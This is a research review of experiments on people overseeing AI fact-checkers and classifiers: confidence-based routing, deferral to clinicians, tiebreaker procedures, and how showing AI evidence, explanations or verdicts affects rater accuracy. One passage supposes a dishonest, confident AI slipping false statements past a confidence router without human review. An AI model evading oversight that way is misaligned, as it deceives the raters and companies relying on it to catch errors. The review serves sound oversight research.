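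Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, which puts this pairing in the region of automation. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% against 78.7% for the model alone, a difference too small to show which did better. Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated worker, who chose between their own answer and the AI's using only their confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. Scores rose 2.6 points with GPT-4o and fell 1.4 with Llama. Unlike the simulated worker, the real workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

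The figure of a quarter may partly reflect workers' lack of information rather than distrust of the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but workers saw only one response to each question and could not know that rate.

The data also barely test double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the level of trust workers showed, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. The estimates reject complete neglect of the overlap, but they don't show how aware of it workers were. ChatBench is good evidence of under-reliance, but double counting by people who use an AI assistant is still mostly a prediction.

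### A rater who reads evidence

Parts of the model suit fact-checking well. Each sentence is scored as either accurate or inaccurate, and quotations work much like cues. The rater's and the assistant's evidence may overlap far more than in ChatBench, because if both search the same web, they will often find the same pages. Showing the assistant's quotations to the rater can increase the overlap. A rater who has read them already has much of the evidence behind the assistant's verdict, and double-counts it if they then treat the verdict as independent confirmation.

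Other assumptions fail when the assistant shows evidence without a verdict. The model assumes that the AI's message, whatever its format, conveys exactly the AI's log-odds, but a list of quotations conveys no such number. Raters see the cues themselves, so they can recognise an article from an earlier search, or accept one quotation and reject another, which a single trust weight can't describe. The Llama result suggests that this difference matters, since people who could inspect the reasoning did better than a rule that used only two numbers.

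In the model, the person's own evidence is also fixed before the AI's message arrives, as it was in ChatBench, where workers answered first. But a rater who receives the fact-check at the start may never look for evidence, and the formulas have no term for what that rater would have found without the assistant.

Finally, the AI in the model passes on the full weight of its evidence, whereas a fact-checking assistant selects what to show, as in the strawberry example. Three supporting quotations picked by an assistant should count for less than three that a rater came across by chance. The ChatBench estimates do not show whether raters discount them in this way.

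## Experiment: sending an AI fact-checker's uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues tested the simplest kind of router, which uses only the AI's confidence. Their raters were less accurate than the AI overall, so routing could improve accuracy only if people outperformed the AI on the sentences where it was unsure.

### The sentences, the checker and the raters

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers removed personal information, split the answers into sentences and asked three trained fact-checkers to label each one. They used single sentences because good golden labels are easier to collect for a sentence than for a whole answer. They also dropped every sentence that at least one fact-checker thought did not need checking. Dropping these sentences makes the labels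 more dependable, but a company that checks whole answers would have to deal with them too.

The researchers trained the AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on worked examples written by a separate group of skilled raters. These raters followed the steps of the strawberry fact-check and used the same search tool as the AI. A program rejected any example in which a quotation did not match its source or an explanation cited no evidence. The same raters also compared pairs of fact-checks, and the researchers trained a reward model on their preferences. The checker's verdict is the majority of up to 50 runs, and the reward model only selects which run to show when the checker serves as an assistant.

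The researchers recruited the ordinary raters from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Each rater completed a tutorial, had to answer every question on a short quiz correctly, and spent the rest of a paid hour rating sentences, with instructions to put quality before quantity. In the first wave, raters worked without AI assistance and gave each sentence 5.32 ratings on average, or about 10,200 in all. The researchers had recruited for 800 hours, so each rating took a little under five minutes on average, including the tutorial.

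The scoring slightly favors the AI. Raters got no credit for choosing "can't confidently assess", whereas the checker always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate" and so could be right even when it was close to guessing.

### Where the 1.6 points come from

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the average individual rater on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote for each sentence raised the human score to 80.6%, with ties counted as "inaccurate". An appendix that repeats the routing with newly collected ratings gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7%.

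The paper's main regression shows that 80.6%, not 84.7%, is the right figure for people's score in the first wave. In that regression, the gap between the AI and people is about 3.5 times as large, in log-odds, as the gap between the AI and the hybrid. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 3.4 if people scored 80.6%, but only 1.6 if they scored 84.7%. The AI scored higher than people on either figure.

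If five people were each right 75.1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. These raters' majority vote was far less accurate, so they must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

Jain and colleagues then set a confidence threshold of 0.62. They kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above the threshold and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The first and last rows of the table are the paper's figures, and the middle row is calculated from them.

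| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The theory's routing rule explains the result. People rated 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them. Overall accuracy therefore rose by 14.6% of 10.8, or 1.6 points, from the AI's 87.7% to the hybrid's 89.3%. The researchers found this gain statistically significant (p = .012). Of the 280 sentences people rated, they got about 200 right and the AI about 169, so the hybrid gained about 30 correct answers in 1,918.

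People were also less accurate on the sentences the AI was uncertain about, but their accuracy was only about 11 points lower than on the AI's confident sentences, while the AI's was about 32 points lower. Routing worked because of that difference. If people's accuracy had fallen as steeply as the AI's, routing would not have helped, even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

The table also shows that this router missed about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors, because it didn't send people sentences where the AI's confidence was above 0.62. Even flawless raters could have corrected only the 111 errors among the 280 sentences they were sent, which would have brought the hybrid to about 93.5%.

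Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each answer, on a four-point scale, but did not use these ratings in their analysis. In Steyvers and colleagues' image experiment, confidence ratings from both the people and the AI added about seven points to the accuracy of the combination. A router that also used people's uncertainty might have left some of the 280 sentences with the AI.

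### How solid the gain is

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest hybrid accuracy, and they measured that accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences. When the best of many thresholds is chosen this way, its measured accuracy is partly due to luck, and the p-value does not account for this. They name the lack of a separate set for choosing the threshold as a key limitation.

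Two findings suggest that the hybrid's gain was not all luck. First, the hybrid beat the AI over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result does not depend on one exact threshold. Second, when the researchers applied the 0.62 threshold to ratings from later in the project, the hybrid scored 90.3%, close to the 90.4% given by the best threshold for unassisted raters in that wave, 0.7. This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one group of raters. It is only weak evidence about new sentences, because the later raters judged the same sentences, with the same AI verdicts and confidence figures.

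A small number of errors in the golden labels could erase people's lead. There are only two possible labels, so a sentence that the specialists got wrong counts for people when it should count for the AI, or the other way round, and correcting it moves the gap by two. If the specialists and the ordinary raters had made the same mistake on 15 of the 280 sentences where the AI was right, people's lead of 30 would disappear. The researchers' spot checks of the labels were reassuring, but the AI's least confident sentences are probably also the hardest for specialists.

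The method also needs the AI's confidence to match its accuracy. It did in this experiment, where the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences it rated with 50% to 62% confidence. But Jain and colleagues warn that other AI raters may not be well calibrated.

The checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from 2024, and the sentences are older. A newer checker would probably be more certain about many of the 280 sentences and get more of them right. If it got 71.3% of them right, sending them to the same people would gain nothing. It would still have its own uncertain cases, and the many-task tests of 2026 examine whether ordinary raters would do better on those. The 1.6-point gain shows that routing can work in one realistic setting, but it is not a good estimate of what routing would add today.

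### Deferral to clinicians

Google DeepMind researchers had already used confidence to divide medical work between AI and people, and had tested the approach more carefully. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe their system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC uses the score that an existing diagnostic AI gives a medical image to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis or hand the image to clinicians. It doesn't require changes to the diagnostic AI, which regulators and manufacturers often don't allow hospitals to make.

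CoDoC learns from past cases, using only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. For every possible score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right, and it defers to the clinicians where they are right more often. Jain and colleagues' rule assumes that people will do better when the AI's confidence is low. CoDoC checks this against the clinicians' record, so it could also defer at a high score if clinicians did better there.

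The researchers considered simply searching for the best thresholds, much as Jain and colleagues did, but rejected this because medical datasets contain few positive cases. As a result, many thresholds look equally good on the available data, but only some of them will work on new patients. CoDoC instead smooths its estimates, so that a few unusual cases cannot determine the boundary. The researchers set the amount of smoothing on separate validation cases and used the final test set only once.

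The main test used mammograms from two English screening centres, covering 25,856 women, 414 of whom had breast cancer. In British screening, two readers interpret each scan and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while finding as many cancers, and it cut the clinicians' reading work by 66%.

The tuberculosis results were more mixed. The researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays. With three of them, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%. For the other two, the researchers showed that no way of deferring to clinicians based on the score could have significantly improved the results, because the score did not separate out the cases where clinicians would do better.

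The experiment was reconstructed from records. The English readers had made their decisions in ordinary practice, on scans taken between 2012 and 2015, without knowing that an AI would later pass some of the cases to them. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore referred to "hypothetical medical settings" when it announced the work.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

People may answer differently once they know that an AI has passed them a case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI sorted the photographs by whether they contained an animal, and left about 1% of them for people to judge.

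The researchers took 80 of these deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half, and showed them to 198 people from Prolific. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully, but did not test this.

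Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other three conditions. This 8.7-point loss was larger than their 5.1-point gain on photographs the AI had got right. People already tended to agree with the AI's correct answers, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers than a wrong one.

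These effects are large enough to matter for a router. If the note had the same effect on Jain and colleagues' raters, 3.5 more points on 14.6% of the sentences would raise the hybrid's score by about half a point, a third of the gain from routing. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other tasks, though two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the note.

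Researchers may misjudge a router's benefit if they estimate it from raters who saw both easy and hard sentences. Jain and colleagues' first-wave raters judged all 1,918 sentences and got no messages about the AI. In real use, raters would see only the hard sentences and would soon work out why. They might then concentrate more or tire sooner, and scores from mixed sentences can't show which. The researchers later gave raters only low-confidence sentences, along with different parts of the AI's fact-check.

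### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI

A router that sends people only the uncertain cases misses the AI's confident errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a procedure of the same name that uses disagreement instead of confidence. A person and an AI judge the same item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, working independently, breaks the tie.

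The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with it. The tree therefore beats the AI if the AI is wrong and both people are right more often than the AI is right and both people are wrong. When all errors are unrelated, with people right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, the formula for the tree's accuracy is:

*accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)*

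The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

With the individual raters' 75.1% accuracy and the AI's 87.7% from the fact-checking experiment, the formula gives 89.2%, almost exactly what routing achieved. But this method would need about 1.3 human judgments per sentence, or some 2,500 in total, while routing used about 1,500 because only 280 sentences needed five or so ratings each. The 89.2% is also too optimistic, because the fact-checking raters often made the same errors. When the AI is right and one person is wrong, the second person is more likely to be wrong too, and the two overrule the AI by mistake.

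The procedure showed the same weakness on data from real tasks. Berger and colleagues replayed it on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. It beat a majority vote of three people every time, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it scored below the AI alone on all six, so it never reached complementarity by the usual definition. These results held up when the researchers chose the AI's cut-off on some cases and scored it on others.

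The procedure could still be useful to a company unwilling to let an AI decide alone. At least one person independently reaches every final verdict, whereas Jain and colleagues' router accepts 85% of the AI's verdicts without human review. A dishonest AI that is confident can get a false statement past the router, but under this procedure a person would have to make the same mistake. The company can also adjust the AI's cut-off to reduce the kind of error it most wants to avoid. If the AI flags almost everything as dangerous, almost every item needs two people to clear it before it gets through.

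In a second paper, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the more common arrangement in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, the tree was more accurate in every one, by 4.45 points overall. The difference lies in what happens when a person's own answer conflicts with the AI's:

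| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer is the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer is the person's | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, however, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. The tree may suit a medical service that counts all errors alike, but it suits AI oversight poorly if the raters' job is to catch the AI's errors.

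The comparison also gives the tree an advantage, since the tree sent 22% to 49% of cases to a second person while the advised person always worked alone. Like CoDoC's evaluation, the comparison reuses recorded answers, so none of the tiebreakers knew they were settling a dispute.

A study of Google's mammography AI, with 175,000 women in Britain's National Health Service, offers some evidence from a more realistic setting. O'Hare reported for Imperial College London that the AI detected more cancers than human readers and raised fewer false alarms. In one part of the study, it also cut the time spent reading scans by almost a third. But according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), a third expert had to settle disagreements between the AI and a radiologist more often than disagreements between two radiologists.

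## Experiment: ten ways of showing an AI fact-check to raters

A router that sends people the AI's uncertain cases still leaves them to judge those cases alone, so Jain and colleagues tried showing raters the AI's own fact-check of the sentences it was unsure about. The idea looks unpromising because the checker had been about 11 points less accurate than people on the 280 sentences that the router sent to them.

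The researchers saw three possible outcomes. Raters might trust the assistant and do worse. They might notice that they were better at the task than the assistant and ignore it. Or they might benefit even from a fact-check with a wrong conclusion, because it quotes websites word for word and because spotting a bad step in its reasoning would teach them something about the sentence.

### How the groups differed

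This second wave had ten groups of raters from Prolific, and each person could join only one. Jain and colleagues recruited for 256 hours of rating per group, let people return for up to three sessions, and spread those who had taken part in the first wave evenly across the groups. One group worked without help to provide a new baseline, since raters may do better or worse at different times and improve with practice.

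The other nine groups saw a blue box above the sentence with some or all of the checker's output:

- One group saw only the search results, meaning the checker's queries and the links and snippets that came back.
- One saw the search results and the evidence.
- Four saw the search results, the evidence and the explanation. One of these groups also saw the verdict, one the confidence, one both, and one neither.
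- Two saw only the verdict, either by itself or with the confidence.
- One saw two complete fact-checks without confidence figures, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Raters can sometimes infer the verdict even when it is left out. In the strawberry fact-check, the explanation of the second claim ends by calling strawberries a good source of the nutrient, so anyone who reads it knows the verdict.

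Jain and colleagues warned raters in the tutorial that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes, and again in the box that its contents could be misleading. Raters who were shown the assistant's confidence saw a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and were advised to read it as the likelihood that the fact-check had reached the correct rating.

Each group rated the 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower. The researchers included more than the 280 sentences because good assistance might have made it worthwhile to send people more. Their main results still cover the 280. They report the accuracy of the average individual because the groups produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote.

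### One display beat no help

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | not significant (p = .609) |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | significant (p = .023) |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | not significant |
| The other five displays with an explanation or verdict | 67.3% to about 71% | not significant |
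| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | not significant (p = .367) |

The range for the five displays is calculated from the paper's regression. The paper's text gives the baseline as 67.3% in three places, and the separate scores for sentences that the assistant got right and wrong average 67.4%, so the 69.3% in a chart caption is almost certainly a mistake. With the caption's figure, evidence would have led by four points instead of six.

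Raters shown the evidence were significantly more accurate than raters in only two of the other groups, those shown the verdict with confidence (p = .043) and those shown the opposed fact-checks (p = .003). The comparison with search results is the most useful for explaining why evidence might help. Every quotation in the evidence list also appears in the search results, so the evidence group had no extra facts, only the AI's choice of which few snippets to read first. That choice would explain the 4.6-point gap between these two groups if the gap is real, but the experiment was too small to establish that it is.

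The evidence display's lead over no help is also uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with one baseline, which makes a lucky result more likely. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = .023 would be about 19%. The true figure is somewhat lower because the tests share a baseline group. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about .006, well below the evidence display's .023. The regression is consistent with a gain of anywhere from about one point to eleven. The best of nine displays probably benefited from luck, so the six-point estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

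Besides the p-value, the breakdown by the assistant's verdict favors Evidence. It fits the researchers' suggestion, made beforehand, that quotations could help even when the assistant was wrong.

### When the assistant was right and when it was wrong

The assistant's verdict was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111. The paper gives every figure in the next table except the 45%, which follows from the other two figures in its row.

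| What raters saw | Verdict right (169) | Verdict wrong (111) | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When raters saw the assistant's explanation and verdict, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on sentences the assistant judged correctly and fell by about 16 on sentences it got wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. Of the 111 sentences the assistant got wrong, an unaided rater would correctly judge about 68, a rater who saw the explanation and verdict about 50, and a rater who saw only evidence and search results about 71.

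Adding the confidence to this display changed little. Raters then scored 84% where the assistant was right, and their loss where it was wrong was still large (p < .001). This is odd because the confidence was 62% or lower for all 280 sentences. The display showed raters, in words and numbers, that the assistant's verdict was little better than a guess, and many followed it anyway.

The way Jain and colleagues chose which fact-check to display may help explain this. Raters saw the run that the reward model scored highest among those that agreed with the majority verdict, so even a wrong verdict came with the checker's best-looking argument for it. If 60% of the runs judged a sentence "accurate", raters saw a polished case for "accurate", and the only sign of doubt was one small number. A rater who judged by the quality of the argument would have been much too confident.

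Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on the assistant when they see its verdict with either its explanation or its confidence. The evidence is strong for the explanation but thin for the confidence. The verdict with confidence significantly lowered accuracy on the assistant's errors (p = .042), and the verdict alone did not. But the regression estimate for the verdict with confidence is −0.356 in log-odds, and the estimates for the three displays that missed significance run from −0.172 to −0.343. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to roughly 53–57% with all four displays. A safer reading is that every display containing a verdict or an explanation probably did some harm on sentences the assistant got wrong, and that combining the two did the most.

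A company could easily miss this harm. If the accuracy figures in the table held for other sentences, showing the explanation and verdict would give higher average accuracy than showing evidence whenever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time, and it was right 87.7% of the time on the full test set. A company that tested the displays on its ordinary mix of sentences and looked only at average accuracy would then choose the one that leaves the most AI errors uncorrected. The router avoids this problem because it sends people only the sentences on which the assistant is often wrong.

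### What "wrong" covers

The claim that evidence "does not hurt" holds only in a limited sense, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by a verdict that the evidence group never saw. The 64.0% therefore covers sentences with sound quotations and sentences with misleading ones.

Suppose the quotations were sound for half of the 111 sentences and raised accuracy there by 15 points, but were one-sided for the other half and lowered it by 10. The average gain would be 2.5 points, which is what the experiment found. That average would hide the loss from one-sided quotations, the case that matters for oversight. The published breakdown isn't enough to distinguish this possibility from one in which the evidence never lowers anyone's accuracy. That would require labeling the quotations as sound or misleading.

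If the estimate for the evidence group is about as uncertain as those for the other groups, the data are also compatible with a loss of around six points on items the assistant got wrong. The experiment showed that evidence does much less damage than an explanation with a verdict, but it did not show that evidence does no damage.

The AI was also unsure about all of these sentences. A confidently wrong checker has probably found several quotations that point the same way, and a rater who sees only those may have little reason to doubt them. Shi and colleagues call evidence-focused help a promising starting point but say researchers should test it on confidently wrong answers, which routing by confidence may keep from human review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* adds that the result comes from a single domain and type of task.

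Raters' own searches don't reliably protect them against poor quotations either. In another experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Search results and opposed fact-checks

Search results alone and the pair of opposed fact-checks produced no detectable overreliance, but also no detectable benefit when the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both kinds of assistance.

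The low overreliance would be less encouraging if raters were ignoring the assistant, since it could not then mislead them. With the opposed fact-checks, raters scored slightly below the unaided group both where the assistant was right and where it was wrong. The explanation and verdict that strongly influenced raters when shown alone stopped influencing them when shown beside an equally confident argument for the opposite answer.

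The researchers built this display from existing runs. For each sentence, they took the highest-scoring run that ended in "accurate" and the highest-scoring run that ended in "inaccurate". This works on uncertain sentences because, with about 33 usable runs and a confidence of 62%, there are still about a dozen runs with the less common verdict to choose from. It would work badly on a sentence like the one about strawberries, where only one or two runs had that verdict.

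The experiment tested a weak version of debate, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They had not trained the model to argue for both sides, the two arguments did not respond to each other, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. With a dozen more sentences to read, raters paid by the hour had good reason to skim. Studies with trained debaters or several rounds test debate more fairly.

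### Paying raters for accuracy

Raters might rely on an assistant because careful checking is hard and earns them nothing extra. Earlier research had found that people overrely less when they earn more for being right, so Jain and colleagues added a bonus and repeated three of the conditions: no help, evidence alone, and evidence with an explanation and verdict. Raters earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

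| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of the three changes is significant. The bonus did help unaided raters on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). People also found these sentences harder, so extra effort may have helped there.

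The bonus did not reduce overreliance. Raters shown the explanation and verdict still did far worse on items the assistant got wrong than unaided raters who could earn the same bonus (p < .001). The estimated gap was larger than without the bonus, partly because the unaided raters had improved. This suggests that some raters read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, and that laziness was not the main problem.

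Among raters who could earn a bonus, showing evidence also no longer had a significant advantage over giving no help (3.5 points, p = .348). The bonus groups with assistance worked a week after the one without it, so timing may have affected this comparison.

A better-designed bonus might have done more. Reaching the target depended partly on luck, since a rater who gets 70% of sentences right has about a 42% chance of passing with exactly six ratings and about a 25% chance with twelve. The scheme rewarded people for rating few sentences as well as for rating them accurately. The researchers did find that the bonus slowed raters down, by about the same amount whatever they were shown.

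### Time per sentence

Every display made raters slower than the unaided group, even the displays that gave an answer. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, probably because they had the most raw text to read, and they gained almost nothing from it. Showing evidence also slowed raters considerably, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people were following the links to read the sources. Raters tended to take longer when the display included the AI's confidence.

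Slower rating isn't necessarily bad if raters spend the extra minutes checking sources. But a company with a fixed budget has to choose between assisted ratings and a larger number of unaided ones. More ratings per sentence improve the majority vote, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of paid hours. The experiments fixed the hours when recruiting, but the comparisons of routed accuracy below don't use equal numbers of votes.

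### The 91.3% result

The paper's best result comes from a follow-up with the evidence display. Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they recruited raters for another 375 hours and opened the task to everyone in the pool, including people from all the earlier experiments. They collected an average of 6.42 ratings per sentence on the 611 sentences, or one rating for every 5.7 paid minutes if raters filled all the hours. Ratings in the first wave took about 4.7 minutes each, on an easier mix of sentences.

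On the 280 sentences, the average individual was right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, or on about 237 sentences, compared with about 200 for the unaided majority in the first wave and 169 for the AI. Using these majority votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the 280 sentences went to unaided people. The difference between 91.3% and 89.3% is statistically significant (p = .001).

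The cause of the difference is less clear. The 89.3% came from the first wave, when raters were new to the task. The 91.3% came from a group that included people who had already done hours of it, some of them with the assistant. The follow-up also collected more ratings per sentence, and its raters worked only on uncertain sentences, while the first wave also included the easy ones. Any of these differences could have raised the score even if the evidence had no effect. Jain and colleagues mention practice as a possible reason for the high accuracy.

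### Practised raters

A third wave came closer to a fair comparison. Jain and colleagues ran four conditions at about the same time, each with 800 recruited hours and all 1,918 sentences: no help, evidence, evidence with explanation and verdict, and the full display, which added confidence. Anyone in the pool could take part and could work in more than one condition. To keep the votes comparable, they capped the ratings so that each sentence had the same number in every condition, 3.61 on average.

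The researchers included the two fuller displays because these had helped raters most when the assistant was right. A verdict might do more good than harm on sentences where the AI is more confident, and so more often right. The researchers also hoped to mix displays, showing evidence for the sentences the AI was least certain about, the full fact-check for those in the middle, and only the AI's verdict for the rest.

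Unaided raters had become much more accurate. Over the whole test set, the average individual was right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the average was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. This 6.8-point gain is larger than the gain from evidence in the second wave.

Evidence didn't significantly help these raters, and the full display lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). New raters had scored about the same, 69.8%, with the explanation and verdict, so the assistant's argument seems to have cancelled what the experienced raters had gained from practice.

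| Third-wave raters | Routed accuracy, threshold 0.62 | Routed accuracy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% | 90.4% (0.70) |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% | 90.7% (0.70) |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 89.3% | 89.7% (0.70) |
| Full display with confidence | 88.9% | 89.2% (0.72) |

Routing still worked in every row, because even raters misled by the full display were more accurate than the AI on its uncertain sentences. But the benefit of showing evidence shrank to 0.2 points at the original threshold, or about four of the 1,918 sentences. The best threshold was at most 0.75 for every display, so better assistance did not justify sending people a larger share of the work.

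Mixing displays didn't help either. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays led to higher accuracy than showing only evidence, as the researchers had expected, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When people rated everything without routing, assistance raised their accuracy, but not to the AI's 87.7%.

The third wave also makes it possible to break down the 91.3%. The majority votes marked "about" in the table are calculated from the routed totals.

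| Raters on the 280 sentences | Ratings per sentence | Majority vote right | Routed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no help (first wave) | 5.32 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Practised, no help (third wave) | 3.61 | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Practised, evidence (third wave) | 3.61 | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Open to earlier raters, evidence (follow-up) | 6.42 | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Half of the two-point gain appears once the raters have practice, with no assistant and fewer votes. Most of the rest appears between the last two rows, and the extra votes are probably the cause, since the display is the same and individual raters average about 75% accuracy in both. Only the small step between the middle rows isolates the effect of evidence. Nobody tested practised raters without help and with 6.42 ratings per sentence, which would settle what caused the gain.

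Raters shown evidence did better than raters with no help by 6 points in the second wave, by 3.5 among raters with a bonus, and by about 1.5 among practised individuals in the third wave. Because all three differences favour evidence, it may well have a small benefit. The strongest argument for showing evidence is that it never did worse than no help in these comparisons, whereas the fuller displays sometimes did. A company that employs newcomers for a few hours could reasonably show them evidence, but one that keeps its raters for months would probably gain more from their experience.

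### A moving target

Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" because models keep improving, and they conclude that researchers need repeatable methods for testing assistance. In their own data, however, the AI's verdicts and confidence figures were the same in every wave, and only the people changed. This change alone reduced the benefit of one display from six points to almost nothing. The researchers warn that assistance tested on one kind of rater may not transfer to others, "or even the same raters at a later time".

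They attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on fact-checking tasks that other teams had given the same pool. There are other possible causes. People who find the work easy may be more likely to return for it, and some raters may have recognised sentences, since every wave drew on the same 1,918. Raters who had used the assistant earlier may also have learned something from it, such as how to phrase a search better or to split a sentence into claims. If so, the assistant would have helped the "unaided" group too, and the third wave would understate its value.

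The reason for the improvement matters because Jain and colleagues propose building assistants that teach raters to do better work over time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment that could test such an assistant. It would randomly assign people to four groups, three of which would practise fact-checking. One would see the AI's verdict first, one would see evidence and have to commit to an answer before seeing the verdict, and one would work without AI. The fourth group would do an unrelated task. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without the assistant. Using new claims would prevent people from scoring well just by remembering old ones, and comparison with the group that practised without AI would show whether the assistant taught people more than ordinary practice does.

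Trattner cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved pupils' practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. An AI tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided this harm. In a four-week study of fact-checking through dialogue with an AI, people did better while they had its help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell whether the AI caused the decline.

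## Other fact-checking experiments: verdicts, explanations and sources

Two years before Jain and colleagues, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) also found that people catch more of an AI's errors when they read evidence than when they read its argument. Their experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, was much smaller and used an older model. They paid 80 people from Prolific to judge claims that crowdworkers had written, using facts from Wikipedia, to fool other people.

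Each person was in one of five groups of 16 and judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave a verdict and its reasons. The fourth group saw two such paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group saw both the passages and the single explanation. ChatGPT worked from the same ten passages, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

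On average, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. Explanations were also faster to use than passages, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
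|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not notice a problem. The reasons they gave most often were that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

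People who saw explanations for both sides avoided most of this harm but lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. They had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could write a plausible one for either side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting paragraph stated the claim as fact.

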